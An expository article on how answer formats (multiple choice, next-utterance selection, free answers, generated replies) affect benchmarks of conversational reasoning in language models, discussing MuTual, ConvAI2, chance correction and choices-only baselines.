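# Multiple-choice and free-generation tests of conversational reasoning: does the answer format change the conclusions?

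## Answer formats and conversational reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots run on such models, and people mostly use them by exchanging messages over several turns. To test how well a model handles conversation, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark's answer format determines whether the model picks an answer from a list or writes its own.

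Multiple-choice tests are popular because a script can grade them by comparing letters. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found multiple choice in 40.0% of them and free responses in 46.4%, with some using both. Users, however, rarely give a model a list of answers to choose from. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, estimate that at most 7.2% of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare answers. They also argue that recognizing a good answer and producing one are separate skills. If the two skills were closely correlated, multiple-choice tests could replace free-generation tests, which are harder to grade. Researchers have to measure how close the correlation is.

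### What conversational reasoning demands

To follow a conversation, a listener has to understand each sentence and also keep track of who knows what, since people can leave the room and miss things. This requires theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around characters who leave a discussion and return.

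A listener also has to combine things said at different moments. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) contains 10,197 multiple-choice questions about dialogues, collected from English exams for Chinese learners, and about 85% of the questions require more than one sentence of the dialogue. In one dialogue, a woman remarks that tomorrow is Christmas Day, a man says that his birthday is in two days, and the reader must choose the date of his birthday. The dialogue never states the answer, December 26, so the reader has to combine the two remarks and know the date of Christmas.

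Speakers also convey meaning without stating it. "Can you close the window?" is a request in the form of a question about ability, and *ZenGen* (2026) gives it as an example of an indirect speech act. Sun and colleagues note that a speaker who says that cola tastes like medicine probably means that they don't like cola.

Finally, a participant has to choose what to say or ask next. *Advances in Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension* (Zhang and Zhao, 2021) counts making decisions and writing questions among the field's tasks, alongside answering questions. Sometimes the participant should hold back. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of long dialogues, includes cases where a user presses for an action plan although the agreed conditions for acting have not been met. In another case, a user mentions a cat in passing and, more than forty turns later, asks for ideas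 for flowers at home. Lilies would be a fluent and otherwise sensible suggestion, but they are toxic to cats.

### One conversation, four tests

Suppose Maya, Ben and Owen are planning a dinner for Saturday. Maya says she has a table at Lotus, a Thai restaurant, for seven o'clock. Ben goes out to take a call. While he is away, Owen mentions that his sister is coming too, and that the last time she ate peanuts they spent the night in the hospital. Maya moves the booking to Roma, an Italian restaurant across town, at the same time. Ben comes back and says, "Saturday's easy for me, I can walk there from work." It is Maya's turn to speak.

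Owen never asks for a different restaurant, but Maya infers that he wants one. Ben's "there" refers to Lotus, so he will walk to the wrong place unless someone tells him otherwise.

An evaluator can turn this into a test of next-utterance selection. The model receives the conversation and four candidates for Maya's next turn, such as "Great, see you at Lotus," "We've moved it to Roma, still at seven," "Let's make it Sunday, then" and "I hope your sister feels better, Ben." It outputs a letter, and a script checks it against the key. *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this four-candidate format. Its main score, recall at 1, is the share of conversations in which the model ranks the right candidate first.

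In the multiple-choice format, the evaluator follows the conversation with a question, such as "Where does Ben think the dinner will be?", and four options: Lotus, Roma, Ben's office and Owen's house. The three wrong options, called distractors, vary in quality. Roma is a strong distractor because the dinner will be there, so a model that fails to separate Ben's belief from the facts will pick it. Owen's house is a weak one because models are unlikely to pick it.

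A free-generation test asks the same question without the options. The model might write "Lotus" or "the Thai place, because he missed the change." Both are correct, but a script that searches for the word "Lotus" would reject the second. It would also accept "not Lotus any more, Roma," which is wrong. The grader therefore has to compare the answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. A person can do this, or a second model can, using a method called answer matching.

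A generated reply is the closest of the four to ordinary use. The model sees the conversation and an instruction to write Maya's next turn. There is no question, and so no hint that Ben's beliefs are the thing to think about. Many different replies would be fine, which rules out a single reference answer, and evaluators often write a list of requirements instead. Ye and colleagues do this for 209 dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, with 6,317 requirements in all. A program checks one of their six task types, and other models judge the rest. Each requirement has a weight, and they compute two scores:

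- importance = (total weight of the requirements that the reply meets) / (total weight of all requirements)
- strict = 1 if the reply meets every requirement, and 0 otherwise

Some tasks also have a gate, a requirement so basic that failing it sets both scores to zero. For the dinner, the gate could be telling Ben that the place has changed, while naming Roma has a weight of 2 and keeping the hour right has a weight of 1. "We had to move it, but it's still at seven" passes the gate and gets an importance score of 1/3 and a strict score of 0. "See you at seven!" fails the gate and gets zero on both, although its one factual claim is true. Under this kind of grading, GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 22 model configurations that Ye and colleagues tested, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses.

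| Test | What the model sees | What it produces | How the evaluator grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-utterance selection | Conversation and candidate turns | A choice of turn | Script compares the choice with a key |
| Multiple choice | Conversation, question and options | A choice of answer | Script compares the choice with a key |
| Free answer | Conversation and question | Its own answer | Person or model compares it with a reference answer |
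| Generated reply | Conversation | Its own next turn | Person, model or program checks requirements or judges quality |

Free generation consists of free answers and generated replies. Comparing two rows isolates the effect of format only if the task stays the same. The multiple-choice question and the free answer differ only in whether options are given, as do next-utterance selection and the generated reply. The multiple-choice question and the generated reply also differ in task, so a model could correctly answer "Lotus" and still write "Great, see you Saturday."

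Changing the task can affect scores greatly even when the answer format stays the same. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models two kinds of four-option question. Most models scored 80% or more when they read a dialogue and picked a speaker's belief, desire or other mental state. But when they saw only a description of the mental states and picked how the dialogue continued, most scored near or below 25%. Gemini 3 Pro, at about 83%, was the one clear exception. An evaluator who used multiple choice for the first task and free generation for the second could easily have attributed the gap to the format.

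### Chance level

A model that picks blindly among k options is right 1/k of the time. This is the chance level, 25% for four options and 50% for two. For free answers it is close to zero, since random text almost never names the right restaurant. Raw accuracies from the two formats therefore start from different floors. The usual correction moves the floor to zero and leaves a perfect score at 1:

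corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With k = 4 and an accuracy of 70%, this gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. Suppose the model can solve 60 questions out of 100 and picks answers at random for the other 40. It will get about 10 of those right, for 70 in total, and the formula recovers the 60 it solved. When questions have different numbers of options, an evaluator can correct each one separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, does this.

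But test-takers, human or not, usually neither know an answer nor guess blindly. Frary's 1988 teaching module, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, presents an older version of the same formula for school exams and calls the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer. A model that can always rule out Owen's house and guesses among the other three options is right a third of the time. Its corrected score is 11%, although it doesn't know a single answer. The corrected score therefore doesn't estimate how the model would score without the options.

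The correction for chance never changes the order of models within one test if every question has the same number of options and the models answer them all, because it rescales every score by the same rule. It can change the order when scores are averaged over tests in different formats. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a post about the company's public ranking of models, gives a hypothetical example in which model A scores 0 on a free-generation test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads by 26 to 25 on raw averages, but B leads by 5 to 2 if the evaluator corrects for chance and treats anything below chance as zero. Without that zero floor, the formula turns B's 40 into −20 and A stays ahead.

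### Two kinds of validity

Unlike height, conversational reasoning cannot be measured directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test's designers say it measures. Bean and colleagues describe it as the degree to which the score is evidence for a claim about the ability.

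Either format can mismeasure conversational reasoning. A multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a model understands Ben if the model finds the right option by its length or tone. With free answers, the score partly reflects wording if the grader rejects "the Thai place."

Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble those in which people use the system. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) treat it as whether findings carry over to naturally occurring situations. They list five common departures from real use: synthetic language, artificial tasks, participants who would never use the system, scripts that tell people what to say, and interfaces that allow only one turn. Answer format is thus only one part of ecological validity. The dinner conversation is synthetic in all four versions, and asking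 for a generated reply doesn't change that. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) also separates realistic content from realistic style. The dinner example is probably more realistic in content than in style, since people do miss changes of plan but don't usually discuss them so tidily.

How realistic a test format is also depends on what the system is used for. Balepur and colleagues point out that some systems do compare given answers, for instance when one model grades the output of others. A multiple-choice test resembles the work these systems do.

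Evaluators sometimes use less natural dialogues so that wrong replies are easier to interpret. Ye and colleagues, for example, studied real failures of a Chinese chatbot to decide what to test, then wrote or rewrote all the dialogues themselves, because raw logs are hard to control and a failure in them can have several causes. Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of benchmarks.

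### Level, ranking and diagnosis

Changing the answer format can change models' scores, their ranking, or the conclusions about what a model can and cannot do. Evidence about one of these effects is often weak evidence about the others.

The level of accuracy matters when someone needs an absolute judgment, such as whether a chatbot is accurate enough to release. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same 150 news questions to six models, once with five options and once with none. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. Blind guessing explains little of this drop, since correcting 86.9% for a chance level of 20% still leaves 83.6%. Models probably also gained from recognizing the right option or eliminating wrong ones, and strict grading of free answers may explain some of the drop too. Frary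 held that no theory predicts how much easier options make a test, and that only experiments can show it.

Someone choosing between two models needs only their ranking. In the news study, the relative patterns held across formats, so the lower scores would not have changed the choice. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that several models changed rank significantly when they answered without options. These results are compatible because a change of format preserves the ranking if it lowers every model's score by about the same amount, but can reverse it if some scores fall much more than others.

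A stable ranking of models does not guarantee stable score levels. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services relative to their quality, provides an example unrelated to answer format. Dropping six of its ten reference benchmarks barely changed the order of models (the rank correlation was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order), but it changed the distances between them enough to slow the whole price index.

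A diagnosis of why a model fails is the most detailed conclusion a test can support, and the easiest to lose in an average score. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested the small model Llama-3.1-8B on stories with two-option questions. Its overall score was 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But it recognized what characters knew or believed 99.4% of the time and predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time, far enough below chance to show that it systematically favored the wrong option. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state raised the prediction score to 63.2%, so it would be too strong to conclude that the model cannot predict behavior.

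Answer format can also change diagnostic results more than the totals show. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult patient cases, tested seven models on six cases in both multiple-choice and free-response form, with the same patient, image and clinical question. Of the 42 pairs of model and case, 8 passed as multiple choice and 12 as free response, a modest difference. Yet 16 verdicts flipped between the first format and the second, 10 from fail to pass and 6 from pass to fail. With only six cases, and a single spinal case supplying 6 of the 10 improvements, these results don't establish which format is easier. But a hospital checking whether a particular model could handle a particular case would have got the opposite answer more than a third of the time by switching formats.

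## What next-utterance selection measures

Early chatbot researchers used next-utterance selection partly because they had no easy way to grade model-written replies. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, collected almost a million two-person conversations from chat rooms where users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other with technical problems. To make a test item, they cut off a conversation and kept the message that came next. They then drew nine other messages at random from elsewhere in the test set and had a model rank all ten. They scored the rankings on measures including recall at 1, on which random guessing gets 10%.

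This procedure needs no human labels, so it works on a corpus of any size. But the randomly chosen distractors usually come from conversations about something else. In one example from an easier version of the test, with only one distractor, a user asks about moving some drives and is told that it won't work like that. The true reply suggests buying an enclosure and copying the files over USB. The distractor explains how to list and stop running programs. Someone who doesn't know whether the drives can be moved will still pick the true reply, because it is about storage.

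A simple baseline, TF-IDF, shows how well a model can do by matching topic alone. It counts the words that a candidate shares with the conversation, giving more weight to rare ones, and ignores word order and who said what. On the ten-candidate test it picked the true message 41.0% of the time, slightly more often than a simple recurrent neural network (40.3%), while a better network, an LSTM, reached 60.4%. A selection score measures how well a model detects whatever separates the true reply from the distractors, which here was largely vocabulary. Lowe and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed choosing distractors that resemble the true reply.

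### How well people do

Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) tested people on this task in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*. They used conversations from films, Twitter and the Ubuntu chat rooms, each with the true reply and four random ones, so chance was 20%. The participants were 145 paid online workers and 8 "lab experts", who were volunteers from a computer science department. The table gives recall at 1.

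| | Films | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 65.9% | 74.1% | 52.9% |
| Lab experts | 69.7% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| Neural network | 50.6% | 66.9% | 66.2% |

The Ubuntu figure for paid workers excludes ten who claimed to know Ubuntu well, but those ten did no better, scoring 52.0%. The lab experts' scores have margins of error of 7 to 10 points because there were only eight experts.

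Lowe and colleagues concluded that the task is feasible and that machines had room to improve. The Ubuntu column also raises a question about construct validity. The paid workers probably scored below the 2015 neural network because they didn't know the technical vocabulary, which the network had learned from the training data. Most of them were fluent English speakers, so a weaker understanding of conversation is an unlikely explanation. The lab experts also spent about 50% more time on the survey, so some of their lead may come from effort.

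The film scores are low for a different reason. In one item, someone says "yo" and the other person answers that it's Mark. Almost anything could follow. The true reply is the screenwriter's next line, but a random line from another film may fit as well. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) raises the same objection, that a conversation doesn't necessarily have one correct next turn. One remedy is to ask several people which candidates are appropriate. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes two scores based on such judgments: one counts a reply as correct if at least one judge chose it, and the other weights each reply by the number of judges who chose it.

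### How MuTual's authors wrote the wrong replies

Cui and colleagues designed MuTual so that matching topics would not be enough to identify the right reply. They started from listening exams in Chinese high schools, in which students hear a conversation and answer a question with three options. Graduate students of English served as annotators and turned the exam questions into 8,860 selection items. For each item, an annotator cut the conversation after the clues to the answer had appeared, then wrote a right reply from the exam's correct option and two wrong replies from its incorrect options. The annotator also wrote a third wrong reply from the correct option, to make each item involve a further kind of reasoning. Every wrong reply had to make sense on its own and fail only in context. Two inspectors checked the items and discarded those whose answer they doubted.

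Cui and colleagues also encouraged the annotators to copy phrases from the conversation into the wrong replies. As a result, 9.98% of the words in right replies also occur in the conversation, compared with 10.63% in wrong ones. TF-IDF was right 41.0% of the time on Ubuntu but only 27.9% on MuTual, where chance is 25%. After the correction for chance, its score fell from 34% to 4%. The LSTM fell to 26.0%, but part of that drop may be due to its having only about 7,000 training items instead of a huge corpus.

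To see which kinds of reasoning the items require, Cui and colleagues labeled a sample of the test set:

| Type | Share | Example of what the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intention prediction | 31% | A student who has just received a scholarship will stay in school |
| Multi-fact | 24% | Which of several prices and dates belong to a painting |
| Situation | 16% | Where the speakers are, or how they know each other |
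| Attitude | 13% | A singer whose legs shook at her first concert was nervous |
| Other common sense | 9% | A fully booked restaurant is popular |
| Algebra | 7% | Two tickets at $4.50 cost $9 |

The best model in 2020, a version of RoBERTa, chose the right reply 71.3% of the time, while three specialists in language processing averaged 93.8%.

### What a selector can skip

One MuTual item shows how much reasoning a correct choice requires. A man tells a woman she has forgotten her phone. She thanks him, and he asks whether she enjoyed her dinner. She says everything was perfect at his restaurant, Johnny had his own place to play, and she had time to talk with her sisters and their husbands. The four options for his next line are to thank her for the compliment, apologize that she isn't having a good time, say goodbye to his brother, or tell his "honey" to hurry because they'll be late for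 the dinner.

Cui and colleagues intend the model to infer that the man is a waiter and the woman a customer, which rules out the brother and honey replies. The apology is wrong because she is happy. But a model could pick the right reply without working out that the man works there, that Johnny is probably a child, or that the woman is leaving. She has just praised the restaurant, and only one candidate mentions both a compliment and a restaurant. The word "perfect" is enough to rule out the apology.

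Asking the model to write the man's reply could reveal some of these gaps. A model that took him for a relative might write "I'll watch Johnny next time, so you can talk for longer." It could also write "Thank you, see you again soon!" That reply would be acceptable, but it requires hardly more inference than the selection item and wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

The candidate replies can also reveal which facts matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FCM*, discuss an item in which a shopkeeper defends the price of a suit made of Italian material. In one candidate the material comes from Italy, and in another it comes from France, so comparing them shows that the country of origin is the fact to check in the conversation. A model that writes its own reply doesn't get this hint. Wang and colleagues built a model that compares every candidate with all the others, and it scored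 69.2% on MuTual, against 64.8% for the BERT model it was built on. The comparison may not account for the whole gain, because their model also has a component that checks a reply against the same speaker's earlier turns.

### Removing the conversation

If MuTual's wrong replies are wrong only in context, a model that sees the four replies without the conversation should do no better than chance. Cui and colleagues tested this with two versions of RoBERTa. Without the conversation, the version that scores each reply separately chose correctly 43.7% of the time, and the version that compares all four chose correctly 47.7% of the time. With the conversation, they scored 71.3% and 68.6%. So the first model kept 40% of its advantage over chance, and the second about half, without any conversation to reason about.

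Cui and colleagues emphasize the drop, which they take as a sign that the utterances matter and the dataset is good. These models clearly did use the conversation when they had it, but choices-only accuracy well above 25% means that the replies themselves also contain clues. The first model processes each candidate separately, so its clues must lie in the wording of individual replies. Perhaps replies that annotators wrote to be wrong sound slightly less natural.

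The second model may have had another clue. Annotators wrote both the right reply and one wrong reply from the exam's correct option, so those two often resemble each other. In the restaurant item, the thanks and the apology both concern a guest's evening, while the other two candidates are addressed to family members. The suit item has a similar pair, Italy and France. A model that identified the pair and guessed between the two would be right half the time. This is a conjecture, but an evaluator could test it by checking whether a model that isn't shown the conversation mostly errs by choosing the wrong reply in the pair.

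Cui and colleagues also shuffled the turns, and the second model's accuracy fell by only 3.8%. Order matters a great deal in many conversations. In the dinner example, Ben is mistaken only because Maya moved the booking after he left the room. Either few MuTual items depend on order in this way, or the model was getting them right without relying on it.

### When every other reply is wrong

A selection test normally guarantees that one candidate is good, but a chatbot that retrieves its replies from a collection has no such guarantee. To simulate this, Cui and colleagues made a second version of MuTual, called MuTual-plus, in which a "safe response" such as "Could you repeat that?" replaces one candidate in each item. The safe response is the correct choice only if it replaced the right reply; otherwise, the original right reply is still correct.

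The model now has to judge whether any of the specific replies is good enough, rather than just pick the least bad of four. People did almost as well as before, at 93.0%, while the best model fell to 64.3%. Models trained only on the original MuTual did much worse. The version of RoBERTa that compares candidates got 40.2%, and the version that scores them separately got 55.8%. What the comparing version had learned evidently depended on the kind of candidates in its training data.

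MuTual-plus is closer than MuTual to the task a retrieval system performs, but its answer key is an odd standard for conversation. When the safe response replaces the right reply, "Could you repeat that?" becomes correct even though the other speaker was clear. If a chatbot wrote this after the woman praised the restaurant, it would seem inattentive.

### Scores since 2020

Later models have passed the 71% on MuTual. Microsoft Research Asia's *ACL 2020丨MuTual*, an article about the dataset, reported that the best submission after the dataset's release scored 87%. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *Back to the Future*, reported 93.5% on MuTual's development set, within a point of the specialists' score on the test set. Their additions contributed less to this result than ELECTRA, the language model they started from, which scored 90.7% by itself. On MuTual-plus they reached 83.9%, about nine points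 below people. *PathReasoner* (2024), which used a different underlying model, reported 88.9% on MuTual and 81.5% on MuTual-plus.

These are specialized models from before 2025 that were trained on MuTual's own training items. Scores for frontier models are hard to find, and MuTual is probably of little use for measuring them now. The specialized models' answers differed from the key on about 6% of items, so a model that scored 97% might differ from one at 94% mainly in how it handled debatable items. Newer tests of multi-turn reasoning are often interactive. *MTR-Bench*, by Li, Bao and colleagues, uses 40 tasks that a model has to work through over several turns.

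ELECTRA came close to human accuracy at choosing the next turn but had no practical ability to produce one. It turns text into numbers that a classifier can use and was not designed to write. When Li and colleagues needed written summaries of conversations for another experiment, they switched to a generative model. Someone who wants to measure comprehension alone may see this as an advantage of selection, but it means that a high MuTual score is not evidence that a model can hold a conversation.

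### Harder distractors

MuTual's annotators wrote each wrong reply by hand, which is expensive. Several groups have looked for cheaper ways to make distractors that topic matching can't eliminate. *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (2021) uses a language model to generate replies that are improper but share keywords with the conversation. *DRE* (2025) includes instructions for writing "adversarial negative" replies by reusing words from the conversation or using words that often occur near them, such as "injuries" in a conversation about acrobatics.

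A distractor that shares words with the conversation is harder for TF-IDF to rule out, but it doesn't necessarily test reasoning. In the dinner example, someone following these instructions might write "My sister walked to the hospital for peanuts on Saturday." A model can reject that because it's absurd. "Great, see you at Lotus" is wrong only because the booking has changed, so a model must have followed the change to reject it.

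Ghosal, Shen and colleagues let a model find the hard options for *CICERO* (2022), a dataset of questions about dialogues, some of them from MuTual. The procedure, adversarial filtering, starts from a large pool of machine-written wrong answers:

1. Give each question its true answer and four wrong ones from the pool.
2. Train a model to find the true answers on 80% of the dialogues, and have it score the options for the rest.
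3. Replace the wrong answers that the model easily rejected with others that it scores highly.
4. Split the data afresh and repeat until the model's accuracy stops changing.

Ghosal and colleagues needed 14 rounds of filtering. Annotators then found that 14% of the questions had more than one correct answer among the surviving options. A filter meant to keep wrong answers that a model rates as likely to be correct will also tend to keep answers that are actually right. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) instead has people label the candidates and allows several right replies per turn.

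Training on hard distractors doesn't make a model better at selection in general. *Pneg* (2022) found that models trained on adversarial replies improved on tests with the same kind of distractor but got worse on tests with random ones. Because a model's selection score depends on the distractors, an evaluator who reports one has to say where they came from.

### Selection scores and the quality of replies

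Testing whether a good selector also writes good replies requires scoring the same systems both ways. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 chatbot competition that did this on a small scale. Each chatbot received a persona, a few sentences such as "I like to ski", and had to get to know a stranger. In the automatic round, it ranked 20 candidates for the next turn, only one of which was the true one, so chance was 5%. The organizers called the score hits at 1, which is the same as recall at 1. *TransferTransfo* (2019), a paper on Hugging Face's entry, explains that the 19 distractors were random turns from other dialogues. In the human round, paid workers chatted with each finalist for four to six turns and rated how much they enjoyed it from 1 to 4, giving 100 ratings per system.

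| System | Hits at 1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 80.7% | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 64.8% | 2.44 |
| Organizers' retrieval baseline | 55.2% | 2.44 |
| Lost in Conversation | 17.1% | 3.11 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 13.8% | 2.33 |

Lost in Conversation won the competition with a selection score about a fifth of Hugging Face's. People rated human chat partners 3.48 on average, and the winner's rating was closer to that than to the second-place system's. The result surprised Dinan and colleagues, so they had two annotators rate a sample of the conversations again without knowing which system was which. Both annotators preferred Lost in Conversation.

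Five systems are too few to estimate a correlation, a limit that Dinan and colleagues acknowledge for their automatic scores in general. The reversal also depends on one system, Lost in Conversation. Without it, the human ratings follow the same order as the selection scores, with one tie. The competition shows that a system can be poor at selecting the next utterance and still be the best conversational partner in a group, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

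The annotators' comments suggest that Hugging Face lost because its chatbot asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word 107 times, while people did so 12 times. Each question might have been a reasonable next turn, but a test that grades one turn at a time can't detect that there were too many. The earlier turns in the selection test also all came from a conversation between two people, so a model never had to continue from its own mistakes. In live chats, some finalists contradicted themselves within a few turns or asked about something the person had just told them.

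Dinan and colleagues also found that some selection scores depended on shallow cues. When they added the other speaker's last message to the list of candidates, most models' scores fell because the models tended to select that message. They also rewrote the personas to avoid sharing words with the replies, for example changing "I am on a diet now" to "I need to lose weight". This sharply reduced the retrieval baseline's score. Hugging Face's model was the most robust to both changes.

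A low selection score can also reflect the method of choosing, as well as a failure to understand. A generative model can rank candidates by likelihood, the probability it assigns to each reply as a continuation of the conversation. *PsyAgent* (2026) applies this method to ConvAI2's validation data with four small modern models from the Llama and Qwen families, which score between 22% and 29%. Hugging Face's 2018 entry scored 80.7% on the competition's test set. This gap isn't good evidence that chatbots have become worse at conversation, because Hugging Face trained its model on this dataset, and likelihood probably favors common phrases whether or not they fit. GPT-2 had the same difficulty on MuTual, where it scored 33.2% by likelihood, although the sentences there were easy for it to predict.

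Likelihood predicted reply quality better when researchers used it without distractors. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words a person actually wrote next, with lower values meaning better prediction. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper on Google's chatbot Meena, reports a strong correlation between perplexity and human judgments of whether replies were sensible and specific. That is encouraging for automatic metrics, but perplexity is a different metric from selection accuracy. Dinan and colleagues also note that perplexity doesn't account for how a model turns word probabilities into a full reply. Both studies predate today's chatbots, and neither settles how selection scores relate to the quality of those chatbots' replies.

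### The case for selection

ConvAI2's other metrics were not obviously better than next-utterance selection, and one of them, F1, could reward a nonsensical reply that a selection test would not have. F1 measured how many words a generated reply shared with the true one. Dinan and colleagues found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entrant's F1 score.

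Selection also separates understanding from style. Zhang and Zhao describe dialogue systems as having two parts, one that encodes the conversation and one that produces the output, and selection and generation can share the first. If the encoding loses the fact that Ben missed the change of restaurant, both a choice and a written reply may go wrong. Better comprehension therefore plausibly helps in both formats. That doesn't show that comprehension limits the quality of replies in practice, and Hugging Face's problem of asking too many questions looks more like one of style.

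The argument is strongest for systems that retrieve their replies, because their task is to choose well. Lowe and colleagues note that such systems produce fluent text, because people wrote it, and that their designers can remove offensive replies in advance. Even for these systems, a realistic test would draw its candidates from the system's own search results, which are likely to be more alike than random messages and may not contain a good reply.

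Lowe and colleagues also argue that selection approaches generation as the list of candidates grows, until the model is choosing among all possible replies. That is true of the task, but recall at 1 would no longer be a suitable score, because the list would contain thousands of good replies and all but one would count as errors.

The 2015 Ubuntu corpus paper defended selection as a useful metric "for the time being". Models of that period wrote poor replies, and human graders, the only reliable ones, were too expensive. The paper said that progress in selection should eventually lead to progress in generation, but that a good selection score did not measure the quality of generation. Today's models write fluently, and other models can grade their replies, though with some errors. Apart from its low cost, selection's remaining advantage is that a wrong choice can identify a particular misunderstanding,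 provided the evaluator wrote each distractor to reflect one. For example, choosing "Great, see you at Lotus" indicates that the model missed the change of restaurant.

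## How answer options help a model

In a selection or multiple-choice test, the model's input contains the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues argue that this changes the task from producing an answer to telling the right answer apart from a few others. That is often easier, and sometimes possible without using the question.

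### Producing an answer and picking one out

A question can have many correct answers. For "Where does Ben think the dinner will be?", they include "Lotus", "the Thai place" and every other phrase with that meaning. In a free-answer test, the model writes a response and the grader decides whether it is one of the correct answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model is given one correct answer and several incorrect ones, and it scores if it picks the correct one. To do that, it only needs to detect some feature that the correct option has and the others lack. Being correct is one such feature, but being the longest option may be another.

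Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of tasks by imagining a perfect solver for each. A perfect verifier can tell whether any proposed answer is correct, so it can solve every multiple-choice question by checking the options one at a time. Picking is therefore never harder than verifying. A perfect picker can't necessarily verify answers, because it relies on a guarantee that one option is right. If it were shown only two wrong answers, "Roma" and "Owen's house", it would still pick one.

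How hard it is to generate an answer depends on how many answers are correct. If only one is correct, generating is at least as hard as verifying, and probably harder. A perfect generator can verify a proposed answer by writing its own and comparing the two, but a verifier could generate only by trying strings of text until one passed, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. If many answers are correct, generating gets easier because any of them will do. Chandak and colleagues compare the correct answers to a dartboard. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may be hard to draw, so it may be hard to tell whether a given answer is correct.

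The question about Ben has one correct answer that can be worded in many ways, so options should make it easier. But many replies would be good for Maya's next turn, and writing one of them could be easier than choosing between two candidates that are both nearly right. The argument doesn't predict which format will give the higher score for her turn.

Real models are not perfect solvers, so Chandak and colleagues also compared how well they pick, verify and generate answers. They gave Qwen models of several sizes competition problems from MATH and ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro. In the verification task, a model judged each option separately and scored only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. The models did much better at picking than at verifying or generating, which were about equally hard. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered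 the multiple-choice versions, but even the 32-billion-parameter models generated a correct answer only about 60% of the time.

### How much the options give away

Cui and colleagues hid the conversations in MuTual to measure how well the correct reply could be identified from the candidates alone. Chandak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on general benchmarks, hiding the questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the options and answer keys of some items, then tested it on the options of others. The benchmarks included MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions; and TruthfulQA v2, which pairs a true answer with a common misconception.

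| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

Some clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options end in "J/K", the unit of entropy, and the correct one is "0" with no unit. In a question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option is much longer than the rest.

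These results show how much the options reveal about the answer, but a model doesn't necessarily use that information. The same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options without fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had taught it the habits of the people and programs that wrote the options. A model may also ignore a clue in the options. Gemma 3 27B saw all ten entropy options, calculated 2.88 J/K and picked the nearest, 3.2 J/K. It had calculated the entropy change of the gas alone and overlooked that of the surroundings, which cancels it out.

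TruthfulQA's creators considered this distinction when they revised their benchmark. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options could be paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the post that introduced the two-option version, reports a very high correlation between models' scores on the two versions and concludes that models had not been exploiting the flaw much. It adds that nearly all models scored higher on the new version, although the extra options in the old one should have helped a model that looked for the odd one out. This second argument is weaker, because cutting five or six options to two raises the chance level to 50%. The 83% in the table also shows that the revision left other clues in place.

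Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone does not necessarily stop other models from doing so. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options eight times in random order, without the question, and Ovcharov removed the questions it got right at least five times. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

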